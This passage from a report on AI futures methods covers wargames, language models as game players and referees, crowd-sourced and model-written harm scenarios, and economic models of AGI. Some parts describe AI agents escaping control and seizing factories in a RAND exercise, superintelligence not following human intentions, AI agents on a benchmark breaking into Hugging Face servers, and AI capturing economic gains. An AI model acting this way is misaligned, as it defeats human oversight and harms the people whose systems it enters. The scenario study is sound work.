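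The neglect of safety is harder to dismiss, because these players were unusually worried about AI. In at least 25 of the 43 games, more than half of them worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so, and all five conference games took place at meetings of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI risk is common. If the players' own opinions had driven the result, some team would surely have delayed. The situation probably overrode their opinions, as competition might in a real company, but the cause may have been that they were playing a game. A team that holds back on the last turn misses the climax, and a bad dice roll does no real harm. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026), a commentary on wargaming, observes that games in general give players a strong and unrealistic bias towards action.

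One way to separate these explanations is to change a rule and see whether the pattern persists. The designers could have done this with the "policy tree" they added in 2023, which was based on research into governing advanced AI, but they left the games that used it out of the study. Government players had often struggled to think of effective regulations, so if they still acted too late with the policy tree, a shortage of ideas could not fully explain the delay. Facilitators could also hide which turn is the last, or remove the victory conditions from half of the games.

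Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems. They note that the three facilitators are similar in age, gender and affiliation, and ran the game in slightly different ways. The facilitators also regularly exchanged lessons, so their impressions are not independent. The game leaves out start-ups, which by 2024 were producing many of the best AI systems. The researchers would like other teams to build their own games and compare results.

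Even without such comparisons, one game can reveal a flaw in a plan. If a team negotiates a careful treaty and then loses everything because it never secured its AI models, real negotiators learn to check model security, regardless of how often such a loss would happen in reality. But the frequencies of outcomes in 43 games don't show that real companies will never delay a deployment, and they shouldn't be used to estimate how likely a war is.

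The game was designed mainly for teaching, and its facilitators believe it works. They report that players often arrived worried about privacy and biased algorithms and ended up discussing catastrophe, and that many left with more respect for how easily other people's plans can upset their own. These are impressions from people who ran the games, sometimes as paid workshops, so they are weak evidence of lasting changes in players' beliefs.

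### Exercises at the AI Futures Project, RAND and AI companies

The AI Futures Project has run its own exercise more than 30 times, with players including researchers from leading AI companies, congressional staff and journalists. It lasts four hours, suits eight to 14 people, and starts at the point in the *AI 2027* story, April 2027, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen a copy. Most games end with superintelligence, which follows human intentions in some games but not others. Every game includes cyberattacks, some include an invasion of Taiwan, and a few include a world war.

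This resembles Intelligence Rising, but the agreement between the two games only weakly confirms either. The AI Futures Project's games begin after a theft and in the middle of a race, so they cannot show whether a race would have started or whether better security would have prevented the theft. They are better suited to exploring what governments might do in that situation.

RAND's "Day After" exercises avoid much of the problem of unrealistic endings, because RAND mainly uses them to learn what players wish they had prepared. RAND expects American policy on AGI to develop mostly in response to crises, and each exercise simulates one. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) reports on four runs of a two-hour exercise in which players form a committee of the National Security Council and advise the president.

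In the first turn, a cyberattack on driverless cars, drones, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, investigators have traced the attack to AI agents that nobody controls. The agents are spreading through networks worldwide and have begun to take over factories.

The players' advice depended mainly on who they thought was behind the attack, and the responses they favored were incompatible. If China had launched it, the players considered it an act of war and wanted to prepare for a conflict near Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, the players wanted a broad coalition that included China. If an AI agent was acting alone, they needed China's help within days to lock down networks. A government that wrongly blamed China in the first week could therefore make an enemy of the country whose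 help it needed most.

This result is more useful than a list of endings because it identifies something a government can work on now. The players wanted a way to trace AI-enabled attacks quickly and a channel to Beijing set up before any crisis. They also looked for measures that would help no matter who was behind an attack, such as stronger defences for critical infrastructure, isolation of data centres that might be compromised, and backup systems for health care. The last of these supports the hospital measures that did best in the stress test against the British scenarios. The players could not agree on what to tell the public. Some thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that civilians would wreck equipment needed to end the crisis.

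The players' experience varied widely between runs. Current or former officials filled 17 of the 50 seats, and analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled the rest. The fourth run consisted entirely of officials, but the third had one official and 11 analysts, nine of them junior. Players also didn't have to pay for anything on the list, so the exercise gives little idea of what should come first. Smith and colleagues plan to address this by giving future players some of the capabilities, such as rapid tracing, and seeing whether they help. Intelligence Rising has lacked controlled changes of this kind.

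RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* reports hundreds of simulations, and other scenarios have produced similar lists. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, proposed better biological surveillance and early warning, among other things. Both reports therefore favour investing in ways to find out quickly what has happened.

AI companies also rehearse disasters but publish far less about it. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies were privately working through how the public and politicians might turn on them after an AI catastrophe. The executives thought the most likely trigger was a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, or even power and water. OpenAI confirmed that its teams hold "preparedness exercises" on a range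 of scenarios, which it does not treat as inevitable, but did not confirm that any of them concerned a revolt. Anthropic declined to comment.

If Curi's account is right, the companies are preparing for much the same event as RAND but focusing on its political aftermath. RAND's players looked for ways to shut down dangerous systems and restore essential services. The companies' planners, according to Curi, concentrate on educating members of Congress, because they want to shape the laws that politicians will consider after a disaster. They assume that Democrats would move fast to shut AI down, but would find it hard because so much of the economy now depends on building AI infrastructure. Such planning is normal for a large company, but outsiders cannot tell whether these companies have also practised stopping their own systems, which would matter much more to everyone else.

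### Language models as players

Games with human players are slow and expensive, so few people have repeated one often enough to learn how much of the result was luck. Intelligence Rising reached 43 games in almost four years. Suppose designers want to know whether hiding the last turn reduces the share of games that end in war from 40% to 20%. They would need about 80 games of each kind to have a good chance of detecting that difference, and playing all 160 at the same pace would take more than 14 years. Language models could play them quickly and cheaply, and every player would start from the same instructions.

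This is the best argument for using them, and League and Dawson make a version of it. They want wargames that work like scientific experiments, with controlled variables and enough repetitions for statistics, and they think human players alone could never supply enough games. Their own trial shows why. AI models played Red and Blue, two nuclear-armed countries with a bitter border dispute, in three versions of a crisis:

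| Version | What happened |
|---|---|
| Each side sets its own goals | No war, but some nuclear demonstrations |
| Red also has new tactical nuclear weapons | No war and no demonstrations |
| Red has orders to settle the dispute on its own terms | Nuclear attacks |

League and Dawson had expected far more escalation. In an earlier study summarised by Stanford HAI, five language models escalated conflicts in ways that were hard to predict. In a more recent study by Kenneth Payne, tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95% of simulations. One explanation is that models learn from texts full of threats and deterrence theory. League and Dawson suggest another explanation, that the goals in the game cause the escalation.

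They played each version only a few times and say they cannot tell which explanation is right. If war breaks out in 20% of games, there is a 51% chance that three games in a row will be peaceful. Their set-up also differed from Payne's in two ways, because their players had no assigned goals at first and could write any move instead of choosing from a menu. Playing all four combinations of these features a hundred times each would probably show which one matters for a given model and crisis. The possible effect of goals is also a reason to look again at Intelligence Rising, whose human teams have had formal victory conditions since 2020.

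Repeating a game many times averages out luck, but not any bias that the games share. A thousand games played by one model are in some ways like a thousand games played by one person. In War on the Rocks (2026), Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie go further and call it a "category error" to treat games between language models as wargames at all, because wargames exist to study how people think. They accept that such games can teach researchers about the models. Their objection is fair when AI players are used to predict a president's decisions. It matters less when AI systems will themselves advise governments or act for them, because the game then tests the system that will be used. League and Dawson expect such uses of AI to become common in national security.

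### Language models as referees

Games like these also need a referee to decide whether each move succeeds, and language models can do that too. Epstein (2026), in *Thumb on the scale*, measured how much the choice of referee affects the result. The test used nine games about a real incident in July 2026, when AI agents taking an OpenAI benchmark broke into the servers of the AI platform Hugging Face. Players stated their odds of success for each action, the referee turned those odds into a target number, and a 20-sided die decided the outcome. Epstein kept all 378 actions and all the dice rolls the same and changed only the refereeing.

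A fixed rulebook gives the same target every time. When a language model could adjust the rulebook's target, rerunning the same model changed 3–6% of the outcomes. When the model set the target freely, rerunning it changed 14–16%, or the results of about six or seven of the 42 actions in an average game. Switching to another company's model added only about three percentage points, a difference that nine games are too few to confirm. Designers should therefore probably decide how much freedom to give the model before deciding which model to use.

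Totals can hide these changes. A panel of four AI referees disagreed with the rulebook on 40 of the 378 outcomes, but the number of successes changed by only eight, because 24 changes went one way and 16 the other. One of the exercise's published findings depended on 15 rulings, and how often it appeared changed every time a referee repeated its work. The effect could be larger in a live game, because real players would respond to each changed ruling with different moves, while Epstein's players followed a script.

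These results raise the question of how consistently human referees rule. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising judge most policy actions at their own discretion, and they differed in how they handled important matters like nationalisation and the safety of the final AI system. Nobody has measured how often a facilitator would rule differently if given the same action twice. Epstein cites the wargaming analyst Stephen Downes-Martin's warning that the referee is really the "dominant player", and recommends that designers publish how they made rulings, how often the referee ruled inconsistently, and how many rulings each conclusion depends on. Human facilitators could do most of this by writing down their reasons and having a colleague rejudge a sample of moves.

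Consistent rulings can still be wrong, and Epstein did not test which ones were right. In games about a technology that does not yet exist, there is usually nothing to check the rulings against. A strict rulebook makes games easier to compare, but its mistakes recur in every game.

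## Scenarios written by the public and by language models

Specialists supplied most of the ideas for the British government's scenarios and for games such as Intelligence Rising. Specialists may miss effects that a nurse, a reporter or a teenager would notice first. Researchers have tried to widen the range of futures by asking many members of the public to write scenarios and by generating scenarios with computers.

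### 119 stories about the news

For *Anticipating Impacts*, Kieslich and colleagues asked 156 people in the European Union to imagine how generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or video, could harm the news five years ahead. They recruited the participants in August and September 2023 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. A third were ordinary news consumers, a third had worked as content creators, such as journalists and copywriters, and a third worked in information technology.

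Each participant wrote a story of about 300 words with a setting, characters and a plot. The main character had to come from the writer's own group, because people in a trial run had struggled to imagine unfamiliar characters. The survey page blocked pasting to discourage people from using a chatbot. The researchers kept 119 stories after discarding 20 that were off topic and 17 that showed at least two signs of machine writing or haste, such as a writing time of under 20 minutes.

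Two researchers separately labelled the harms in 30 of the stories, then agreed on a common list. One of them worked through the rest, adding new harms as they came up. The final list had 50 harms under ten themes: well-being, labour, autonomy, legal rights, media quality, security, trustworthiness, politics, social cohesion and education. Nearly every story involved a decline in media quality. Job losses and fake news were also common. The list contains no benefits because the task asked only for risks and negative impacts.

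| Group | Stories kept | Harms that only this group raised | Examples | Thought a duty to label AI content would not help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News consumers | 35 | 11 | Mental harm, giving up on the news | 15% |
| Content creators | 41 | 4 | Confusion between journalism and advertising | 29% |
| Technology developers | 43 | 5 | Loss of control over AI, lack of regulation | 18% |

Only nine of the 50 harms appeared in all three groups' stories, and 20 appeared in just one group's. This is a good reason to recruit more writers but a weaker reason to recruit from different occupations, because a harm that only one or two people think of will often appear in a single group however the researchers divide the sample. The count also depends on how the researchers labelled the harms. They credited "hacking" only to developers and "cybersecurity" only to news consumers, though the two are nearly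 the same. News consumers may also have written more about mental harm because their main character had to be someone who reads the news.

The researchers then asked participants how to reduce the harm, and the answers included concerns missing from the stories. Content creators, for example, often mentioned copyright protection, although only news consumers had written about copyright problems in their stories. Some participants proposed measures that were not prominent in the debate over the EU's AI Act, such as allowing only vetted staff to use the technology.

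Kieslich and colleagues compared their list with earlier ones drawn from experts and published research. The public's stories added the economic pressure on people who work in the media and the moral compromises it leads to. However, no story mentioned the environmental harm from AI, which several expert lists include, possibly because the instructions had pointed people towards the news. Because of this gap, a government should use the public's list alongside the experts' list, not in place of it. Even a long public list can leave people out, and most of these writers were white and well educated.

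### Benefits, and a test of a law

A later study by the same team, *My Future with My Chatbot* (Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos, 2024), covered benefits as well as harms. It had 106 Americans write about a desirable or undesirable effect of personal chatbots and explain why it mattered to them. The stories described a wide range of both kinds of effect, and varied with the writers' backgrounds and attitudes to AI. The explanations are useful to policymakers because two people can describe the same effect and disagree about whether it is good.

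In *Simulating Policy Impacts*, Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2024) also used scenarios to test a law. They had GPT-4 write three stories about each of the 50 harms, set in the United States in 2029. GPT-4 then rewrote each story as if Article 50 of the AI Act, which requires transparency about AI-generated content, were in force. The researchers checked the stories, dropped those for 11 harms, and had 234 people rate the rest. The raters thought the law would reduce harms to workers and well-being but do little about harms to social cohesion or security.

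These ratings measure how people respond to a story about a law, and the law's real effects could be quite different. GPT-4 had to write as if the law were in force, and it could easily write as if everyone obeyed it too. Many participants in the news study had doubted that everyone would. Some expected malicious users to ignore a labelling rule, and others expected readers to stop noticing the labels, as smokers do with the warnings on cigarette packs.

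### Do language models repeat themselves?

Language models can write hundreds of scenarios in the time a person takes to write one, but the main worry is that they will repeat the same few familiar stories. Barnett and colleagues ran into this problem while preparing their test. They first gave GPT-4 only the ten broad themes and asked for ten stories on each. It covered every harm on the public's list for only one theme, trustworthiness. Of the ten stories about well-being, nine involved mental harm and none involved physical harm, which the public had raised in the form of suicide after online abuse. The comparison is somewhat unfair to GPT-4, because it used the public's list as the standard and so gave the model no credit for harms the public had missed.

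Repetition in scenarios written by language models is easy to overlook when people read them one at a time. *Investigating the Perception of the Future in GPT-3, -3.5 and GPT-4* (Kozachek, 2023) compared 1,080 one-sentence scenarios about Europe, taken from reports by public institutions, with the same number generated by each model. In a blind test, 42 experts could not tell which were which, and they rated the human scenarios as the least human-like. Across the whole collection, however, the human scenarios contained 4,002 different words and GPT-4's contained 2,261, about 43% fewer, although its sentences were only 14% shorter. GPT-4 also predicted that hydrogen would become an important energy carrier by 2030, by 2040 and by 2050, in almost the same words each time. Part of the gap in vocabulary is unsurprising, since the human sentences came from 238 reports by many different writers.

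Those models are now old, but newer ones have the same problem. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal D K and Hatzel, 2026) compared ten models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, with amateur writers on Reddit. Each model wrote two stories for each of 44 writing prompts, and each prompt also had several human stories of 200 to 300 words. Human readers looked at 100 sets of three stories and decided which of two stories had a narrative more similar to the third. An automated method that agreed with them 82% of the time did the same for more than 50,000 sets.

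Given a first story and two others, one by a person and one by a model, the automated method picked the one closer to the first. When a model wrote the first story, the method picked the person's story only 9–17% of the time. When a person wrote it, the method picked the other person's story only 31% of the time. That figure would be 50% if people's stories were as close to each other as to the models'. The leading models seem to write stories near the human average, so a single model-written story can closely resemble human work, but a hundred of them vary much less than stories by a hundred people would.

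The obvious ways to make machine-written stories more varied did little. Thennal D K and Hatzel showed each model the earlier machine-written stories and asked for one as different as possible, but the results still resembled each other far more than they resembled human stories. Raising the "temperature", a setting that makes a model's choice of words more random, hardly affected fully trained models. *Echoes in AI* (2025) found that plot elements from one company's model often recurred in another's output, so using several models may not help much either.

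This evidence comes from short fiction, so the gap may be smaller for policy scenarios. Every human story in the comparison had won at least 100 votes from Reddit users, who may reward surprise more than a finance ministry would. But the GPT-4 test suggests the problem extends to AI policy. It also suggests a remedy, because GPT-4 covered far more harms when it was given the public's list and asked for stories about each item.

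### Polyscene

A second way to impose variety from outside is to search systematically for different scenarios. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) describes a program that does this without a language model. An analyst lists the actors, their aims, and the possible events, with what each event requires and changes. The analyst also chooses the "drivers", the factors that distinguish one future from another, much like the critical uncertainties in the British set. Two scenarios count as different only if at least one driver ends with a different value.

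Each scenario also has to pass four tests:

- It is consistent if no two facts in it contradict each other at any step.
- It is plausible if each actor's moves serve its own aims, respond to someone else's move or prepare for a move that does one of these, and if the events are connected.
- It is relevant if something the organisation cares about has changed by the end.
- It is challenging if it ends differently from what the organisation expects.

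The researchers illustrate this with a simplified version of the oil crisis that Shell prepared for, with five possible events. War can break out in the Middle East, and the United States can then resupply its ally. If it does and the oil producers' cartel is still united, the cartel can impose an embargo. The cartel can also split, after which the American economy can grow. The drivers are whether the cartel is united and whether there is war.

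With a limit of three events, there are 14 possible sequences, including one in which nothing happens. Ten fail the plausibility test because a war or a split has no effect on what anyone does later. Two more fail the relevance test because they leave America's ability to pay for oil unchanged. One of the remaining two is a war followed by resupply and then an embargo, and the other is a split followed by growth. Both go into the set because they have different outcomes on both drivers.

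For larger problems, the program searches every permitted sequence up to the limit and returns one for each distinct ending. It does not rank them by likelihood, so it does not favour familiar futures. Morphological analysis can also cover every combination of outcomes, but it checks only whether an ending contradicts itself, while Polyscene also requires a chain of events leading from the present to that ending.

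Abdelwahed and colleagues compared Polyscene's results with later events. They used news data to describe relations between China, Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States as of 1 January 2021, and asked which of the 15 pairs of countries could end up at war. With a limit of five events, the program found eight endings, which put five pairs at war. Three of those pairs had exchanged strikes by the start of 2026: Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and Iran and the United States. The two false alarms were Iran with Ukraine and Russia with the United States. None of the other ten pairs fought. The researchers did not compare Polyscene with a workshop, a language model or another planning program, so the study does not show whether its scenarios are more diverse than those from other methods.

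Someone choosing five pairs at random would include all three wars only about 2% of the time. But the researchers knew about the wars when they published the program, and they present the exercise as an illustration, not a separate test. A much simpler rule would also have done well. Choosing only the pairs that were already hostile at the start of 2021 (Iran with Israel, Ukraine and the United States) would have found two of the three wars with one false alarm.

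The program could also get the outcome right but some of the steps wrong. In its scenario for Russia and Ukraine, Russia makes demands, Ukraine appeals to Iran for support and threatens Russia, and Russia then masses forces and attacks. Russia did mass forces along the border in 2021, so that step would have been a good signpost, but the appeal to Iran would have been a poor one because the program's own data listed Iran as hostile to Ukraine. In a second exercise, on shipping, the program's output included the possibility that cargo would be diverted from the Panama Canal and shipped round South America. When drought reduced traffic through the canal, the shipping company Maersk instead moved some cargo across Panama by rail. An automated search can find combinations of events that people overlook, but it could not have found this one because the analysts had not included rail as an option.

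### When diversity, plausibility and usefulness conflict

A more diverse set of scenarios is not always more useful for a decision. Suppose that in two scenarios criminals use an AI model to shut down a hospital's emergency department. In one they downloaded the model, and in the other they stole it from its developer. If the only driver is whether the department closes, Polyscene would keep just one of these scenarios. A government needs both, because better security at the developer would prevent the theft but not the download. The analyst can solve this by making the model's source a driver, but has to know beforehand that it matters.

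More diverse scenarios can also be less plausible. An Iranian attack on Ukraine adds as much to Polyscene's count of endings as a Russian one. People could remove the less plausible scenarios, but they may not agree on which those are. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2026) reports that people who rated the same stories for severity, scale and plausibility barely agreed, with an average agreement of 0.07, where 1 would be perfect. Averaging many people's ratings gives a steadier result, and a language model could partly reproduce those averages. In a test on 18 stories, its ratings correlated with the averages at 0.79 for severity but only 0.62 for plausibility.

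In the same study, the researchers tried to make scenarios useful for choosing policies. Members of the public had suggested measures against three harms: political manipulation, unemployment and media sensationalism. The 31 measures against political manipulation alone can be combined in more than two billion ways. The researchers searched the combinations with a genetic algorithm, which starts with random combinations, then repeatedly mixes the best ones and makes small random changes. For each combination, a language model rewrote the stories as if the measures were in force and rated how much less harmful the stories had become. The score also depended on public support and on cost, as judged by the researchers.

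| What counted towards the score | Average number of measures chosen | Average fall in severity (five-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Harm reduction only | 11 | 1.76 |
| Mostly harm reduction, with some weight on cost and public support | 5 | 1.58 |
| All three equally | 1 | 1.28 |

When measures were chosen only for how much they reduced harm, the lists often included some that Barnett and colleagues considered unworkable, such as a law against using AI to misrepresent facts. Also considering cost and public support produced shorter, more realistic lists, which the researchers offer as a starting point for discussion.

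The fall in severity is harder to interpret. The best measure alone achieved almost three quarters of the reduction that 11 measures did. That measure may be very effective, or the language model may make a story milder whenever its instructions mention a new rule. Researchers could test this by having the model rewrite the stories under a rule unrelated to the harm, such as a change to parking fines. If severity still fell by a point, most of the apparent benefit would come from the way the model writes.

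## Economic scenarios computed from a model

Economists who compute a scenario have to state their assumptions, such as how quickly machines take over tasks, and then solve equations to find output and wages. The results may be wrong, but they follow from the assumptions, and anyone can change an assumption and see how the results change. A story written by a person or a language model can describe machines doing nearly all the work while wages keep rising, without explaining how both could be true.

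Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, used this approach to work out what could happen to wages as AI advances toward performing every task people can. Their paper was early in a line of work that *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) traces up to models published in 2025 and 2026.

### Why wages can rise and then collapse

Korinek and Suh divide human work into small tasks and rank them by how much computation each requires. Machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, and that level rises as computing power grows. People can do all the tasks. As long as labour is scarce compared with capital, output is:

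Y = A × [Φ^(1/σ) × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−Φ)^(1/σ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Y is output, K is capital (machines, computers and buildings), L is labour and A is productivity. Φ (phi) is the share of tasks that machines can do. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Korinek and Suh set σ at 0.5 in their simulations, which makes tasks hard to substitute: a hospital with unlimited diagnoses still needs nurses. At that value the equation is much simpler:

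Y = A / [Φ²/K + (1−Φ)²/L]

The wage, w, is what one more unit of labour would add to output:

w = [(1−Φ) × Y/L]² / A

The table applies these equations to an invented economy in which A and L are both 1.

| Share of tasks machines can do | Output if K = 4 | Wage if K = 4 | Wage if K = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 3.2 | 2.56 | 3.54 |
| 60% | 4.0 | 2.56 | 4.80 |
| 70% | 4.7 | 1.99 | 6.19 |
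| 80% | 5.0 | 1.00 | 6.25 |
| 90% | 5.0 | 1.00 | 2.72 |
| 100% | 5.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With four units of capital, automation at first raises wages, because plentiful machines take over some tasks and people can concentrate on the rest. Wages peak when machines can do about 55% of tasks. After that, displaced workers crowd into fewer and fewer tasks, so an extra hour of work there adds less and less. Once machines can do 80% of tasks, labour is no longer scarce. Some people then work at tasks that machines could also do, so an extra worker adds exactly as much output as an extra unit of capital. From that point on, output is A × (K + L) and the wage is A, the same as in an economy with no automation, so workers have lost all their earlier gains.

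More capital postpones the collapse in wages. If capital grows from 4 to 16 while the share of tasks machines do rises from 60% to 80%, the wage rises from 2.56 to 6.25 instead of falling to 1. Korinek and Suh call this a race between automation and capital accumulation. But no amount of capital helps once machines can do every task, because a worker can then add no more to output than a unit of capital.

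If enough hard tasks always remain for people, wages can rise forever. As people save and invest, the output of automated tasks becomes abundant. Human work then limits total output, so each hour of it becomes more valuable, and the growing economy has more to invest. Wages can keep rising even if the share of tasks left to people shrinks towards zero, as long as it shrinks slowly enough.

How slowly automation must proceed for wages to keep rising depends on how fast capital can grow. In a fully automated economy, the long-run growth rate is (A − ρ − δ)/η, where ρ (rho) is how much people discount the future, δ (delta) is the share of capital that wears out each year, and η (eta) is how strongly people prefer steady consumption. Korinek and Suh's values give (0.5 − 0.04 − 0.1)/2, or 18% a year. If the share of tasks left to people shrinks by 1% a year, wages grow by 2% a year in the long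 run. Faster automation helps wages up to a rate of 9% a year and hurts them beyond it. Above 18%, automation outpaces capital growth and wages fall to A.

### Four scenarios from the same equations

Korinek and Suh simulated four scenarios, which differ only in how complex human tasks are and how soon machines can do them. The 20-year and five-year timelines for full automation come from the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton's range for the arrival of AGI.

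| Scenario | Tasks left to people | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Shrink by 1% a year but never run out | Output grows by about 2% a year and wages nearly keep pace |
| Baseline AGI | None after 20 years | Wages rise slightly, then collapse before year 20; output eventually grows by 18% a year |
| Aggressive AGI | None after five years | Wages collapse after about three years, and growth takes off sooner |
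| Bout of automation | Shrink very fast at first, but some always remain | Wages collapse, then start to recover around year nine |

The paper's parameters imply that the wage falls by almost two thirds, from about 1.40 to a floor of 0.50.

The last two scenarios look much the same in their first few years but call for different government policies. In a bout of automation, workers need support until the economy has built enough capital to make labour scarce again. In the aggressive AGI scenario, wages never recover, so people need a permanent source of income other than work. A finance ministry that saw wages collapse in year four could not tell from the wage figures which policy it needed. A better signpost would be whether employers still had important tasks that only people could do.

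Even business as usual, the reassuring scenario, depends on a seemingly minor assumption about inputs in fixed supply, such as land or minerals. When Korinek and Suh added such an input and gave it 10% of income, wages peaked after about ten years, and labour was no longer scarce after 25. Automating research instead raises A, so wages can start growing again after a collapse. The paper does not combine the two changes in one model.

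Korinek and Suh also model a government that slows automation to keep wages growing. In the baseline AGI scenario, it starts doing this in year 14, and wages then rise instead of collapsing. The country loses little output at first, but eventually it gives up almost all the output it could have had.

A collapse in wages need not make people poor. In this model, one representative household does all the work and owns all the machines, so its income rises sharply while its wages fall. In a real country, though, many people own little besides their ability to work. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes a bleaker scenario in which people do not own the gains, because the AI itself captures a growing share of the economy.

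Wages do not collapse in every later model. In Pascual Restrepo's 2025 model, as summarised in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), wages settle at the cost of the computing power needed to replace a person's skill. Total wages are at least as high as before AGI, but their share of the economy shrinks to nothing. Policymakers therefore need to know whether a scenario concerns wages or labour's share of income. *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (Tritsaris, 2025) reports simulations of a different model in which policy can influence the two largely independently.

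### From slow growth to explosive growth

Korinek and Suh take the pace of automation as given. In Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, the pace depends on investment. Spending on chips and research increases the computing power available for AI. Developers use some of this power to train models that can do more tasks, and the rest to run "digital workers" that do those tasks. Output rises, and the world reinvests part of it in AI.

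Users can change the inputs, which include the returns to research and the computing power needed for full automation. One input, the "FLOP gap", measures how much more computing power AI needs to go from noticeably affecting the economy to doing every task. A smaller gap makes automation more abrupt. During automation, the world economy grows at 2 to 20 times its recent average of about 3% a year.

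Jones and Tonetti (2026) reached much lower figures by starting from history. In a preliminary draft, *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, they estimated that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. They project one future in which this gap persists and another in which machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, where the gap is 9.5 points.

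| Model | Assumptions | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| GATE, default settings | Enough computing power can automate any task | Over 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks |
| GATE with extra obstacles | Displaced workers cannot switch tasks, and investors are unsure how far automation can go | 12% a year once AI can do 40% of tasks |
| Jones and Tonetti, historical pace | Machines gain on people by 3.6 points a year | 2.5% a year by 2075 |
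| Jones and Tonetti, computer-industry pace | Machines gain on people by 9.5 points a year | Nearly 10% a year by 2040 |

In the last of these, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always require people. No economy can have infinite income, so the result means only that the equations have stopped being usable.

Much of the disagreement is about "weak links", the tasks that hold back output when everything else is plentiful. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if AI could do some tasks without limit and nothing else changed, output would be multiplied by (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ)), where s is the share of GDP that now pays for those tasks and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. They put s at one third for all cognitive work. With their σ of 0.3, unlimited cognitive work would raise output by just under 20%. The gain would be 50% with a σ of 0.5, and 87% with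 GATE's default of about 0.61. Researchers have little evidence for choosing among these values for future AI.

In the full models, however, other assumptions matter more. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) found that making tasks harder to substitute usually did not prevent very fast growth in GATE. They attribute this growth mainly to how quickly the world can add digital workers, whereas the human workforce grows slowly. In Jones and Tonetti's model, how fast machines improve matters most for the next few decades. If machines keep improving at their historical pace, whether people always have to do some of the tasks makes no visible difference for about 75 years.

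The historical pace of automation is itself uncertain. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over and when, a measurement they call "heroic". If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, their estimate of machines' advantage falls from at least 3.6 points a year to at least 0.1. The 2.5% figure for 2075 is therefore only one possible result of the model.

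Published projections differ widely as a result. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* applied several of them, including those of Korinek and Suh and of Epoch AI, to American GDP. The highest and lowest projections for 2035 are almost a quadrillion dollars apart.

### What data centres have added so far

In *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's 284-equation model of the American economy to study the recent past. He adjusted the model to reproduce what actually happened, then removed the data-centre boom and ran it again. He estimates that by the third quarter of 2026, building data centres had made American GDP about 0.3% higher than it would otherwise have been, or about 0.6% higher counting the accompanying stock market gains.

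The effect is small because about three quarters of the extra spending went on imported equipment, which does not count towards American GDP. By then, spending on data centres and their equipment was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend, and imports accounted for about one percentage point of that. The Federal Reserve also raises interest rates when demand is strong, which holds back housing and other investment.

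An earlier, simpler calculation by Furman suggested a much larger effect. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half*, reported Furman's finding that the American economy would barely have grown in early 2025 without investment in data centres and information technology. That calculation subtracts this investment and leaves everything else unchanged. It does not allow for the imports that would also have disappeared, or for the lower interest rates that might have encouraged other investment. But the newer estimate could be too low. Furman warns in *What If?* that the Federal Reserve's model tends to show small effects, partly because economists estimated its equations from calmer periods.

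Furman's 0.3% measures the effect of building data centres and excludes any gains in productivity, which he calls "debatable and not large". Growth in GATE comes from the work that AI does inside those data centres, so his figure cannot confirm or refute the growth models.

Investment allows a more direct comparison, and GATE's figure is far too high. Under its default settings, the recommended world investment in AI for 2025 is $25 trillion. American spending on data centres and their equipment was still about $840 billion a year in late 2026. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* reports a projection of $10.3 trillion for the eight years from 2025 to 2032, less than half of GATE's figure for one year.

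Potlogea and Ho think this gap partly shows that the world invests too little in AI, though they accept that the model may be wrong in ways that investors can see. Such errors seem more likely to explain most of the gap. With its default settings, GATE also predicts growth of 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. Epoch AI advises users to treat the results as a description of how the parts of the economy interact, not as precise predictions.

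### Slow adoption and hard tasks

Sceptics point out that businesses have to adopt AI before it can transform the economy. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), Federal Reserve staff found that most American firms used AI lightly or not at all, although adoption was growing rapidly. They judged AI's effects on jobs and productivity to be small so far. Labour productivity grew by about 2.5% in the year to early 2026, but productivity grew by only 0.07% on a measure, cited in CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, that removes the effect of working existing staff and equipment harder. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add less than 2% to American GDP over ten years.

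One reply is that weak productivity figures are normal early in a major technology's life. Companies first have to reorganise and train staff, which costs money and produces little that statisticians can measure, so the gains appear late. This "productivity J-curve" is plausible, but it means that weak figures are compatible with both a coming boom and no boom.

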